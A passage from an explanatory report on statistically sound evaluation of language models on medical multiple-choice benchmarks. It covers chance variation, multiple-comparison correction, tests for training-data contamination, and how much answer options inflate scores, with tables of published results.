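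Prompts and grading procedures add further variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that held for MedQA, the correct margin would be ±2 to ±3 points instead of ±1.2.

### Picking the best of many results

A result chosen from many attempts also looks better than it is. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares models, search methods, prompts and ways of ranking passages, all on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. This comparison can show which components matter, but the best combination's score is probably partly luck.

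Suppose a team tries 20 variants that are all equally good, and any two of them differ on 38 questions. The highest-scoring variant will beat the average by about eight questions, or 0.6 points, by chance. If the team instead chooses a variant on MedQA's development questions and runs it once on the test questions, this advantage disappears.

When a team makes several comparisons on the test set, it can correct for their number. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Comparing every pair among twelve models takes 66 tests, so the clearest difference needs an uncorrected p-value below about 0.08%. The *evalci* library applies the correction to all pairs, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

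Nananukul and Kejriwal corrected their 13 main tests with Holm's method. The larger model from each provider beat the smaller one by an average of 8.7 points, but the correction raised the p-value from 2.0% to 6.8%. The p-value is this high because the test treats the six pairs of models as the sample. When they varied the selection of questions instead, the interval for that average was only 8.0 to 9.3 points. These larger models are clearly better on average, but six pairs are weak evidence about larger models in general.

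The same comparison shows how choosing a voting system after seeing the scores can make it look better than it is. A majority vote of all twelve models scored 88.0% over the four benchmarks, against 88.3% for the best single model (p = 47%). The researchers then tried every possible committee. The best had four members and scored 89.4%, which was 1.1 points above the best single model, at 3.1 times the cost. But there are 495 ways to choose four models from twelve, and nobody could have known beforehand which would score highest on these questions.

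A fairer test uses a committee chosen without looking at the results. The six larger models together scored 89.0%, 0.7 points above the best single model. The six smaller ones scored 85.1%, 1.7 points below their best member. The interval for the twelve-model vote extended about 0.8 points on each side, so a gain of 0.7 points would be borderline at best. In the Turkish genetics test, a vote of the three models got 229 questions right, one more than GPT-5.1 alone.

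### Why gains shrink on strong models

Many published gains come from models that make many errors. Liu and colleagues strengthened some of the internal features that a small model uses in reasoning, and its MedQA score rose from 56.8% to 59.7%. The model had missed roughly 550 questions, and the change gave it about 37 more correct answers. For o1 to gain as much, the method would have to fix all 37 of o1's remaining errors.

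The share of errors a method removes is useful for comparing its effect on different base models. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), repeated rounds of retrieval raised a mid-sized model's average over four benchmarks from 72.8% to 78.6% in a single run, removing 21% of its errors. Removing the same share of o1's 37 errors would correct about eight answers, a gain of 0.6 points that would probably be too small to detect on MedQA. A method can therefore gain fewer points on a stronger model even if it removes the same share of errors.

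Some methods seem to help strong models less. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, tested nine models on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks. With an ordinary retrieval system, only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of queries none were. After the researchers rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, all nine models did better on average than with ordinary retrieval. The gains over using no retrieval were generally smaller for stronger models, and the two strongest gained nothing.

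Ordinary retrieval also lowered scores on MedBullets, from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are drops of about 2 and 11 questions out of 308. By Wang's rule of thumb, neither is large enough to rule out chance, but they don't support the assumption that more evidence must improve the answers.

The pattern also appears in multi-agent methods, in which several model instances discuss a case. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a 13.2% improvement for a general Llama model on diagnosis tasks, but only 2.2% for m1, a model designed for medical reasoning. One likely reason is that m1 already does some of what the discussion adds.

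Retrieval does not always help a weak base model, however. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compares two models with 4 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The medically trained model scored 6.8 points higher than its general counterpart (p < 0.01%), but retrieval produced no significant gain for either. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found only small and inconsistent gains across five open-weight models. It did not test the strongest commercial models, which may make better use of what they retrieve.

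Medical training does not always help either. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medically trained models with the general models they came from, on many sets of medical questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 9% of comparisons and significantly worse in 35%, with no significant difference in the rest. According to a shorter companion paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately. A developer who tunes the prompt only for the new model can easily mistake the effect of the prompt for that of the training.

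Extra computation can also be mistaken for a better method. In *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026), taking a vote over one model's repeated answers added 1.3 points, and having it revise its answers over several rounds added 3.3. A retrieval or multi-agent system that calls a model ten times per question should therefore be compared with the same model alone, also called ten times per question.

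## Check whether the system already knew the questions

Even a statistically significant lead may not reflect better medical knowledge if one system was trained on the test questions. Rerunning the test doesn't help, because a system that has memorized an answer has the same advantage every time. The evaluator has to check separately whether the system was trained on the questions, usually without access to its training data.

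### How questions get into training data

MedQA and the study websites its questions came from are public, and developers train language models on text from across the web. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of Dolma, an open collection of training text, that found matches for 99.21% of MedQA's test questions. The search looked for shared runs of eight words. Clinical cases contain many stock phrases of that length, such as "to the emergency department because of chest pain", so some of the matches may not be copies of the question.

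A question can also reach a model indirectly. Study sites publish explanations that give the answer, students discuss questions on forums, and researchers rewrite old questions for new datasets. A model can learn the answer from a paraphrase as well as from the original, but a search for matching text may miss the paraphrase.

Some exposure is deliberate, because developers often train medical models on a benchmark's training questions, as Google did with Med-Gemini. This is legitimate, but the model may learn from questions that closely resemble the test questions.

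Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, argue that any public clinical benchmark has probably been part of some model's training. But a model may not remember a question that appeared only once among trillions of words, so the evaluator needs to know whether seeing the questions in training changed the score.

### How familiarity affects a comparison

When two systems have memorised the same test questions, the gap between their scores shrinks. Suppose system A gets 96% of unfamiliar questions right and system B gets 92%. If both have memorised the same half of the test, they score 98% and 96%, and A's lead falls from four points to two because they differ only on the other half. If only B has memorised that half, both score 96%.

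Some of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models answered correctly in the September 2026 comparison may be familiar in this way, while others are easy, and the scores don't show which.

A system that has memorised the answer key also earns marks on flawed questions. Roughly 37 MedQA questions have wrong or outdated gold answers, and memorising those answers would gain a system up to 2.9 points over one that gave the medically correct answers. That is about four times the gap between first and eleventh place on the Vals AI list.

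### Ask the model to supply missing text

The simplest tests need only the model's written output, so they also work on commercial models. In a completion test, the evaluator shows the model the first half of a question and asks for the rest word for word. A close match with the real second half suggests memorisation. Because some text is easy to predict, a careful evaluator asks twice, once naming the benchmark and once describing the text only as a medical exam question. If the match is closer when the benchmark is named, the model probably associates that wording with the benchmark.

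Nananukul and Kejriwal ran this test with twelve models on 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in wording averaged 22.4 when the prompt named the benchmark and 22.3 when it did not. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 without it.

*MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, reports negligible overlap for every model tested and presents this as strong evidence that the models had not been trained on its texts. A completion test provides weaker evidence than that, because a model may have learned which answer goes with a case without being able to reproduce the case, and developers may train models not to reproduce long passages.

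*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported the first well-known test of whether a model had memorised medical exam questions. Its method, MELD, prompts a model for near-exact copies of a text and measures how similar they are to the original. The test found strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised parts of two popular datasets from other fields, but no evidence that it had memorised official USMLE questions. However, those questions were behind a paywall, while MedQA's were openly available. A follow-up, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), reports that MELD also found no evidence of memorisation in the benchmarks it used. Although a match under MELD is good evidence that a model has seen a text, the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

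Another test hides a wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. The right option wouldn't work, because a capable model could work it out. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 recovered the exact wording of 57% of hidden options in MMLU. Predictable options can cause false alarms, since anyone shown "increased" and "decreased" might guess that the missing option is "unchanged".

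The test can also fail to detect that a model has seen MedQA questions before. MedQA omits one wrong option from each original question, so a model that remembers the website the question came from might supply the omitted option and be marked wrong.

An evaluator can check whether a model has memorised the letters of the correct answers by reordering the options. Wen and colleagues did this with questions that the models had originally answered correctly. Most large models still chose the right answer, but small models often did not. The researchers attribute these failures to memorisation, but they could also occur because some models favour particular letters whatever the question. The test also won't detect a model that has memorised the text of the answer rather than its letter.

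### Compare text probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to similar text outside that data, so the probabilities can provide evidence of exposure to the test questions that the model's answers don't. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities, which largely limits the method to models with public weights.

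One version of the test compares a benchmark's published order with shuffled orders:

1. Calculate the probability that the model assigns to all the questions in their published order.
2. Shuffle the questions 99 times and repeat the calculation for each new order.
3. Compare the results. If the model has never seen the benchmark, the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100.

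This test works only if the model's training data included the questions in their published order. It would miss questions that appeared one at a time on a study website. It can also give a false positive when a benchmark is sorted by subject, because each question makes the next one easier to predict.

Other methods compare the suspected questions with similar questions that the model has not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on models whose exposure to the questions was mostly known. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

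The researchers tested whether two of the methods could tell that the seven medical models had trained on the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA but not on the test questions. The better method, dataset inference, combines several probability measures over many questions. It missed the MedQA training questions for all seven models and detected the MedMCQA ones for four. Overall, it was right in 18 of 28 cases, whereas always answering "not seen" would have been right in 14. The other method was right in 11, counting inconclusive results as failures.

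Dataset inference also produced false positives. It flagged MMLU's training questions as seen by OLMo 2, a general model whose public training data did not include them. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method had detected differences in style or difficulty between the two parts of the benchmark. They conclude that a clear record of the training data is better evidence than any of these tests.

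### Rebuild the question from its options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed a model only the four answer options and a hint about the type of exam, then asked it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. The researchers tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. They left out PubMedQA because its options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe".

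The best two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, rebuilt about a quarter of the questions (26.8% and 25.9%). The lowest rate was 9.3%, for Llama 3.1 8B. All twelve models were more accurate on the questions they had rebuilt. The averages were:

| Test format | Accuracy on rebuilt questions | Accuracy on other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
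| Options hidden | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

Even so, most correct answers were to questions the model could not rebuild. Depending on the model, these questions made up 56% to 71% of the total, and questions it both rebuilt and answered correctly made up 7% to 25%.

A model can reconstruct a question from its answer options without having seen it before. In the MedQA case about the man with painful urination, the options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. A knowledgeable model could guess from these that the question is about a urinary infection with a negative culture. If it also mentioned the patient's trip to Cancún, which the options don't suggest, that would be much stronger evidence that it had seen the question.

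Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 checked 120 of the accepted reconstructions for distinctive details from the originals, and neither found any. Both runs judged that 107 of the reconstructions could be inferred from the options and general medical knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details, so a model that remembered Cancún may have left it out for that reason.

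A question about a textbook association is easier to answer and also easier to rebuild from its options, which alone could produce the 7.4-point difference. To hold difficulty constant, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. Models that had rebuilt a question were hardly more likely to answer it correctly than models that had not (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The difference in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from which questions are easy to rebuild. Familiarity could still have an effect, because if all twelve models had seen a question, comparing them would not show it.

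The results also allow a rough estimate of how much familiarity adds to the score. With the options shown, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 89.6% on all the questions and 88.0% on those it could not rebuild. If its higher accuracy on the rebuilt questions came entirely from familiarity, the benefit would be 1.6 points. The same calculation gives 1.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and between about 0.8 and 1.8 points across all twelve models. The estimate is too high if the rebuilt questions were easier, and too low if the models had also memorized answers to questions they could not rebuild.

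Familiarity with the questions also does not seem to explain why larger models score higher. When only the larger of a developer's two models answered a question correctly, that model was on average 6.5 points less likely than usual to have rebuilt the question.

### Compare older and newer questions

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If it scores lower on these newer questions than on older ones, familiarity may have raised its score on the older ones. This comparison requires only the model's answers, the questions' publication dates and a reliable cutoff date. But the newer questions may also be harder, or depend on medical knowledge that didn't exist when the model was trained.

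The way the questions are written can also change the result. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, and the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the newer papers. A stable score on rewritten questions therefore doesn't prove that the model had not seen the source.

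Licensing exams are a useful test because examiners write new questions for each sitting. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models the Japanese exams from 2019 and 2025 with web search turned off. The government released the 2025 questions after all four models' training cutoffs. The scores below follow from the published counts:

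| Model | 2019 exam (393 questions) | 2025 exam (400 questions) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 96.3% | −0.2 |
| Grok-4 | 95.2% | 96.0% | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.9% | 96.3% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.5% | −1.5 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. With about 400 questions per exam, each has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so familiarity with the questions may still have had a small effect. A large effect is unlikely unless the 2025 exam was also much easier.

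Some newer benchmarks add cases on a schedule so that evaluators can repeat this comparison. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from online medical communities and grades free-text answers against criteria based on doctors' replies. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set. Kimi-K2 had the largest drop, 3.99 points. The full set includes the newer cases, so the gap between old and new cases is somewhat larger than these figures.

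Yan and colleagues also tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without access to medical references. GLM-4.5 scored 22.5% on the full set, 16.2% on the January cases and 20.5% on the January cases with references. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% on the full set to 36.8% on the January cases, and references raised its score only to 37.2%. The references may have supplied newer medical knowledge that the models lacked. If so, part of the drop was due to that missing knowledge and not to the models being less familiar with the cases. But the researchers did not report how much references helped on older cases, where they might have helped just as much.

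*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from published case reports and updated twice a year, has the largest reported drop. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. The pilot used only 200 sets of questions from each half-year, so the margin of error for a difference between two periods is also almost 10 points. Measuring from the highest earlier score makes the drop look larger. Doctors checked the questions in the final benchmark but not those in the pilot, so the newer cases may also have had more flawed questions.

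Scores can fall on new cases even when the system is unlikely to have seen the old ones. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests how well systems find facts in hospital records, which are not normally public. The systems found 73% of the relevant facts on the original set and 70% on a new set built from 2026 admissions. A drop of about three points on another refreshed benchmark could likewise have causes other than familiarity with the original questions.

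An evaluator can partly control for differences in difficulty by testing a second model whose training data extends past the newer questions' publication. If the first model scores five points lower on the newer questions than on the older ones, and the second scores two points lower, the newer questions are probably about two points harder. The other three points could come from the first model's familiarity with the older questions or from its outdated knowledge.

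### Use questions that were never public

Testing a model on private exam questions avoids the need to know its training cutoff. In 2023, GPT-4 did about as well on paywalled USMLE questions as on public benchmarks, according to *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*.

The largest recent test of this kind used 7,485 questions that Germany's national exam institute supplied directly from licensing exams held between 2019 and 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on the first of the two exams and 98.4% on the second. The average student scored between 64% and 75%, depending on the exam and whether the questions had images.

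Three of the models that Cirkel and colleagues tested were also in the September comparison. All three scored higher on the text questions of the second German exam than on MedQA:

| Model | MedQA | Second German exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 89.6% |

If these models' MedQA scores came mainly from memorization, the models should have done much worse on questions with little public exposure. The comparison with the German exam is imperfect because that exam may be easier or have fewer flawed questions. Its questions were also not completely secret, since earlier studies had obtained German exam questions from study platforms.

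A private question set also loses some of its value with use, because sending the questions to a commercial model gives its provider a copy. The evaluator should first get an agreement that the provider will not store the questions or use them for training.

### Estimate and report the effect

Familiarity with the questions probably explains only a small part of the leading models' scores. The reconstruction experiment suggests that it adds one or two points, and the Japanese exams show no clear effect. On LiveMedBench, no model's score fell by more than four points across all cases from after its cutoff, although GLM-4.5 lost about six points on the January cases alone. Newer knowledge and harder cases may explain part of these drops. A reasonable estimate is therefore that familiarity adds between zero and about four points to a leading model's score on a public multiple-choice benchmark,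 but nobody has measured the effect directly on MedQA.

The effect may be larger for models with medical training. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimates that MedGemma 27B had seen about 25% of the questions in a collection drawn from public datasets. The model's accuracy fell notably on 200 questions it showed no sign of having seen, but the quality of its reasoning hardly changed.

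Even one point is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard. But subtracting a standard amount from every score would not help, because exposure differs between models and no available test measures it precisely enough. Instead, the evaluator should report the original score with the following information:

- **Dates:** when the questions first appeared online and when the model's training data ends, or that the developer has not disclosed this.
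- **Training data:** whether the developer trained on the benchmark's training questions, and how it searched for copies and paraphrases of the test questions.
- **Tests:** which familiarity tests the evaluator ran, on how many questions, and with what result. "No evidence of memorisation in a completion test of 180 questions" is accurate, while "free of contamination" claims too much.
- **New questions:** a separate score on private questions or questions from after the cutoff, with its confidence interval and the score of at least one comparison model.

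If a system leads on the public questions but not on the new ones, the evaluator should not present the public lead as a gain in medical ability. But the new set must be large enough to detect a lead of that size. Otherwise, the lead may have failed to appear there by chance.

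## Check how much the answer options contribute

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, so a system only has to pick it out, even if it has never seen the question. Evaluators can estimate how much this helps by hiding the options, changing them, or showing them without the question.

### How options help

A system may pick the correct diagnosis from the options even if it could not have named it without them. It may also find the answer by ruling out the alternatives. Sometimes the wording reveals the answer. Experienced exam-takers distrust options that contain "always" or "never", and many prefer the longest or most detailed one.

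One MedQA question has these options:

- A: foot abduction brace
- B: arthrodesis of the forefoot (surgery to fuse its joints)
- C: reassurance
- D: tarsometatarsal capsulotomy (surgery to release joints in the midfoot)

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed this list to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini without the question. The model inferred that the patient was a baby with an inward-turning foot. It reasoned that braces are for clubfoot and that flexible deformities usually correct themselves, and it chose C, the gold answer. Memory may have helped, since the prompt told the model to recall the answer from its training.

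Given only the answer options, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1% on MedQA, GPT-OSS 120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%. Always choosing A, the most common correct letter, would score only 27.7%. If GPT-5-mini identified some answers from the options and guessed at random on the rest, the options were enough on about a quarter of the questions. It would have answered most of these correctly anyway when shown the question, so the effect on its ordinary score is much smaller.

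### Questions about an invented organ

Griot and colleagues tested how well a system can score on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in total. They also translated the questions into French. The tested models had no access to the textbooks.

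The models still averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered a sample of 100 questions each got 27% right, about what guessing earns.

DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.1%, still got 46.5% when it was given only the options. Its written reasoning contained several exam tactics. In one case it chose an option with highly specific terms because the others were generic, and in another it chose the one that looked most "constructed". It did not favour longer or shorter options. It also made up facts about the organ and assumed that its diseases behaved like real autoimmune diseases, which sometimes led to the right answer.

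The 63.8% doesn't show how much of a MedQA score comes from exam tactics. Language models wrote these questions, and other language models may be unusually good at spotting which option they would make correct. General medical knowledge could also have helped the models a little, although it evidently didn't help the physicians.

Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60). Griot and colleagues suggest that some progress on medical benchmarks may therefore come from better pattern recognition. But greater general ability could also raise both scores, so the correlation doesn't establish that pattern recognition is responsible.

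### Remove the right answer

Another test keeps the question but replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A system that has worked out the diagnosis should choose this new option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, while one that looks for the most familiar option will pick one of the three wrong ones. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this design to examine whether models reason through medical questions or rely on patterns in their training data.

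Cocchieri and colleagues included the same replacement among seven versions of each question. The other six were:

- the original question
- the gold option moved to position D
- the options without letters
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- an open-ended question with no options

Their strictest measure counts a question only if the model answers all seven versions correctly. The table shows accuracy on MedQA in per cent.

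| Model | Original | Gold option replaced by "none" | Open-ended | All seven versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4 | 72.4 | 90.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.8 | 73.0 | 89.6 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4 | 58.1 | 88.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 41.7 | 83.1 | 34.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 65.7 | 4.7 | 73.0 | 2.5 |

The second column of scores evidently reflects a tendency to avoid "none" as an answer, which is a different weakness from a lack of medical knowledge. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, chose "none" correctly on 4.7% of the questions, far less often than it would have by guessing blindly. Yet it answered 73% correctly when the questions had no answer options.

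The replacement can also create flawed questions. In the case of the baby with a heart murmur, both the 22q11 deletion and maternal alcohol consumption were defensible answers. If "none" replaces the deletion, a system that chooses alcohol is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Questions about the "most likely" cause have a similar problem, because one of the remaining options may be unlikely but possible. Evaluators should first have clinicians confirm that all three remaining options are wrong.

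The "none" version also largely determines the strict score, which requires a model to answer all seven versions of a question correctly. GPT-5-mini got the "none" version right on 72.4% of the questions, so its strict score could not be higher than that, and it was 65.9%. It answered the other six versions correctly on 81.9% of the questions.

Leaving out that version reverses a conclusion about medical training. In *ReMedQA*'s averages over three benchmarks, two of the three medically trained models did worse than their general counterparts when all seven versions were included, but all three did better on the other six.

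Some of the remaining inconsistency may be random. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once, and the reasoning models used their default sampling settings. Running the original question repeatedly would show how much of the inconsistency is random.

### Change the case or the exam

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, left the answer options out of 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA and added ten sentences to each case about the patient's hobbies, work or home life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the sentences. One clinician checked them in 51 cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis.

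In one case, a man's kidneys fail two weeks after doctors insert a stent through his arteries. His feet are mottled, and a biopsy shows spindle-shaped gaps in the blood vessels, which points to cholesterol fragments that the procedure knocked loose. An added sentence says he recently installed granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed a kidney crisis from scleroderma, a disease of the connective tissue, and attributed it to silica in the granite. Silica dust is a real risk factor for scleroderma, so the added sentence was somewhat relevant, but it doesn't justify ignoring the biopsy.

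Over all 512 cases, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. Blank space of the same length had no effect, so the content of the sentences caused the drop. GPT-OSS 120B fell only from 80.9% to 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 72.6% to 70.5%, and neither change was statistically significant. However, the reported p-values are rough because they match a calculation that treats three runs of each case as separate cases.

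Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made four structural changes to exam questions to reduce guessing and other effects of the format. The best of the 21 models they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English version and 31 on the Polish one. They found little evidence that the models had seen the questions before. The drop is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show that 28 points came from exploiting the options, because a format that demands more correct responses per question also removes marks for lucky guesses and penalises every random slip.

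### Which effects remain in 2026 models

The order of the options now hardly affects strong models' scores. Moving the gold answer to D changed the MedQA scores of three 2025 models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, by at most 0.2 points. In tests by Cai and colleagues, irrelevant case details mainly affected small models. In the Polish results, however, question structure still had a large effect on a 2026 model.

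Strong models also still have trouble when the right answer is missing from the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about long reading passages. When "none of these" was the correct option, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer 10% of the time. It also chose "none" on 18% of the questions whose correct answer was present. A model that learns to choose "none" more readily can therefore lose marks on questions whose correct answer is listed.

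The problem was worse on medical questions with images. The researchers deleted correct answers and told the models they could leave a question unanswered, but didn't list "none" as an option. The strongest model still answered 54% of the unanswerable questions, and nine models with public weights answered 96% to 100%. The researchers switched reasoning off or used its lowest setting where possible, so the models might do better in normal use.

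### Withhold the options

The most direct test is to ask the same questions without the options. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. Twelve models wrote free-text answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer matched the gold option. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%.

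Nananukul and Kejriwal infer that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options rather than medical knowledge. A simple model helps to test this. Let p be the share of questions that a system can answer unaided, and h its success rate on the others once it sees the options. If the options never mislead it on questions it could answer alone, its multiple-choice score is

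S = p + (1 − p)h.

With p = 50.9% and S = 82.3%, h is 64%. Blind guessing would make h 25%, which accounts for about 12 of the 31 points between p and S. To gain the other 19, the models would have to choose better than chance among the options on questions they supposedly couldn't answer. That is possible, but h will also be too high if the test marks answers wrong when the model knew the medicine.

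**Some questions can't be answered without their options.** The MedMCQA question about a child's molar asks only for "the true statement", and without options countless answers would be true. Others ask for the exception in a list that is no longer shown. Cocchieri and colleagues prepared their open-ended versions by having GPT-4.1 reject such questions and rewrite the rest to ask for the answer directly. It rejected only 14 of 1,273 MedQA questions, but more than a quarter of the MedMCQA questions.

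If the same share of the September questions needed their options, and the models got all of those questions wrong without them, those questions would account for about 9 of the 31 points. Almost all of the 9 points would come from MedMCQA. On MedQA, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.3%, such questions would account for only about one point.

**A different answer can be defensible.** For one patient with an eye allergy, the gold answer is ketotifen eye drops. GPT-5-mini suggested antihistamine drops such as olopatadine, a different drug of the same type. A judge that compares only drug names could reject this answer, although a doctor might well accept it.

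Cocchieri and colleagues graded such answers more generously. Their first judge, Qwen3-32B, matched each answer to the closest original option, so the olopatadine answer counted as ketotifen. If no option matched, a second judge decided whether the answer was a valid alternative. The same models did far better under this procedure, as the table shows. Its last three columns give accuracy without options.

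| Model | Options shown (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | Compared with the gold answer (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 512 diagnostic cases (Cai and colleagues) | Matched to the closest option (Cocchieri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% | 68.2% | 80.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 62.0% | – | 83.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 58.7% | – |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 73.0% |

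GPT-OSS 120B answered almost the same MedQA questions in both large experiments, but removing the options lowered its score by 22 points in one and only 2 in the other. h is 70% under the strict grading and 21% under the generous grading, which is no better than guessing. Most of the model's drop in the September experiment therefore depends on how the researchers posed and graded the questions.

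The grading probably gives too much credit. Llama 3 8B scored 61.4% on the original MedQA questions and 72.2% on the open-ended ones. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options confuse small models, but a more capable judge that looks for the closest option can also mark a near miss as correct. In one case, GPT-5-mini guessed iron deficiency without being able to see a photograph of the patient's nails. The second judge accepted the guess as a valid alternative, although it matched none of the options. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second judge's decisions and considered 81% fully correct.

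**The models may have reasoned less without options.** Counting both prompt and answer, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens (pieces of text) per question with the options and about 530 without them. MedGemma 27B used only about 180 without them, which leaves little room for written reasoning after a long case. These two models and MedGemma 4B had the three largest drops. The token counts are only a rough guide because prompt lengths also differed. MedGemma 27B did little better in the free-text test by Cai and colleagues, which asked for step-by-step deduction, so short answers probably don't explain its whole drop.

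Nananukul and Kejriwal take the large drops of the two MedGemma models as a sign that medical training makes models more dependent on options. The evidence for MedGemma 4B is weak. With options, it scored 85.5% on MedQA in their test but 65.7% in the test by Cocchieri and colleagues, where it did better without options. The 20-point gap suggests that the two teams' setups differed in some important way.

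**Few of the judge's verdicts were checked.** A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 verdicts from the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and agreed with 49. In the other, which the veterinarian rated borderline, the judge accepted an answer that named DNA damage in general when the gold answer was breaks in both strands. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections in the sample, but with a sample that small, up to 11% of all rejections could still be wrong. Correcting that many would raise the mean score by about five points.

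The veterinarian also saw the gold answer, the judge's verdict and its reason before rating them. The review therefore mainly shows that the judge sensibly compared answers with the key. It can't show how many rejected answers a panel of doctors would have accepted as good medicine.

The options still seem to help, since even with generous grading, GPT-5-mini scored 4.3 points lower without them on MedQA and 6.7 points lower on MedMCQA. But the 31-point drop does not measure missing knowledge.

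### Does hiding the options separate small and large models?

In the same experiment, removing the options increased the average lead of a developer's larger model over its smaller one from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple-choice scores understate the gap between small and large models. This matters to hospitals that want to run a small model on their own hardware.

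Without answer options, the gap between larger and smaller models widened for all six developers, but six pairs are few, and the p-value is 6.8% after correction for multiple tests. The result also depends on the scale. With options, the larger models averaged 87.3% and the smaller ones 77.3%. Without them, the averages were 57.6% and 44.2%, so the gap grew from 10.0 to 13.4 percentage points. Measured in odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), however, the gap narrowed, with the larger models' odds falling from about 2.0 times those of the smaller models to about 1.7 times.

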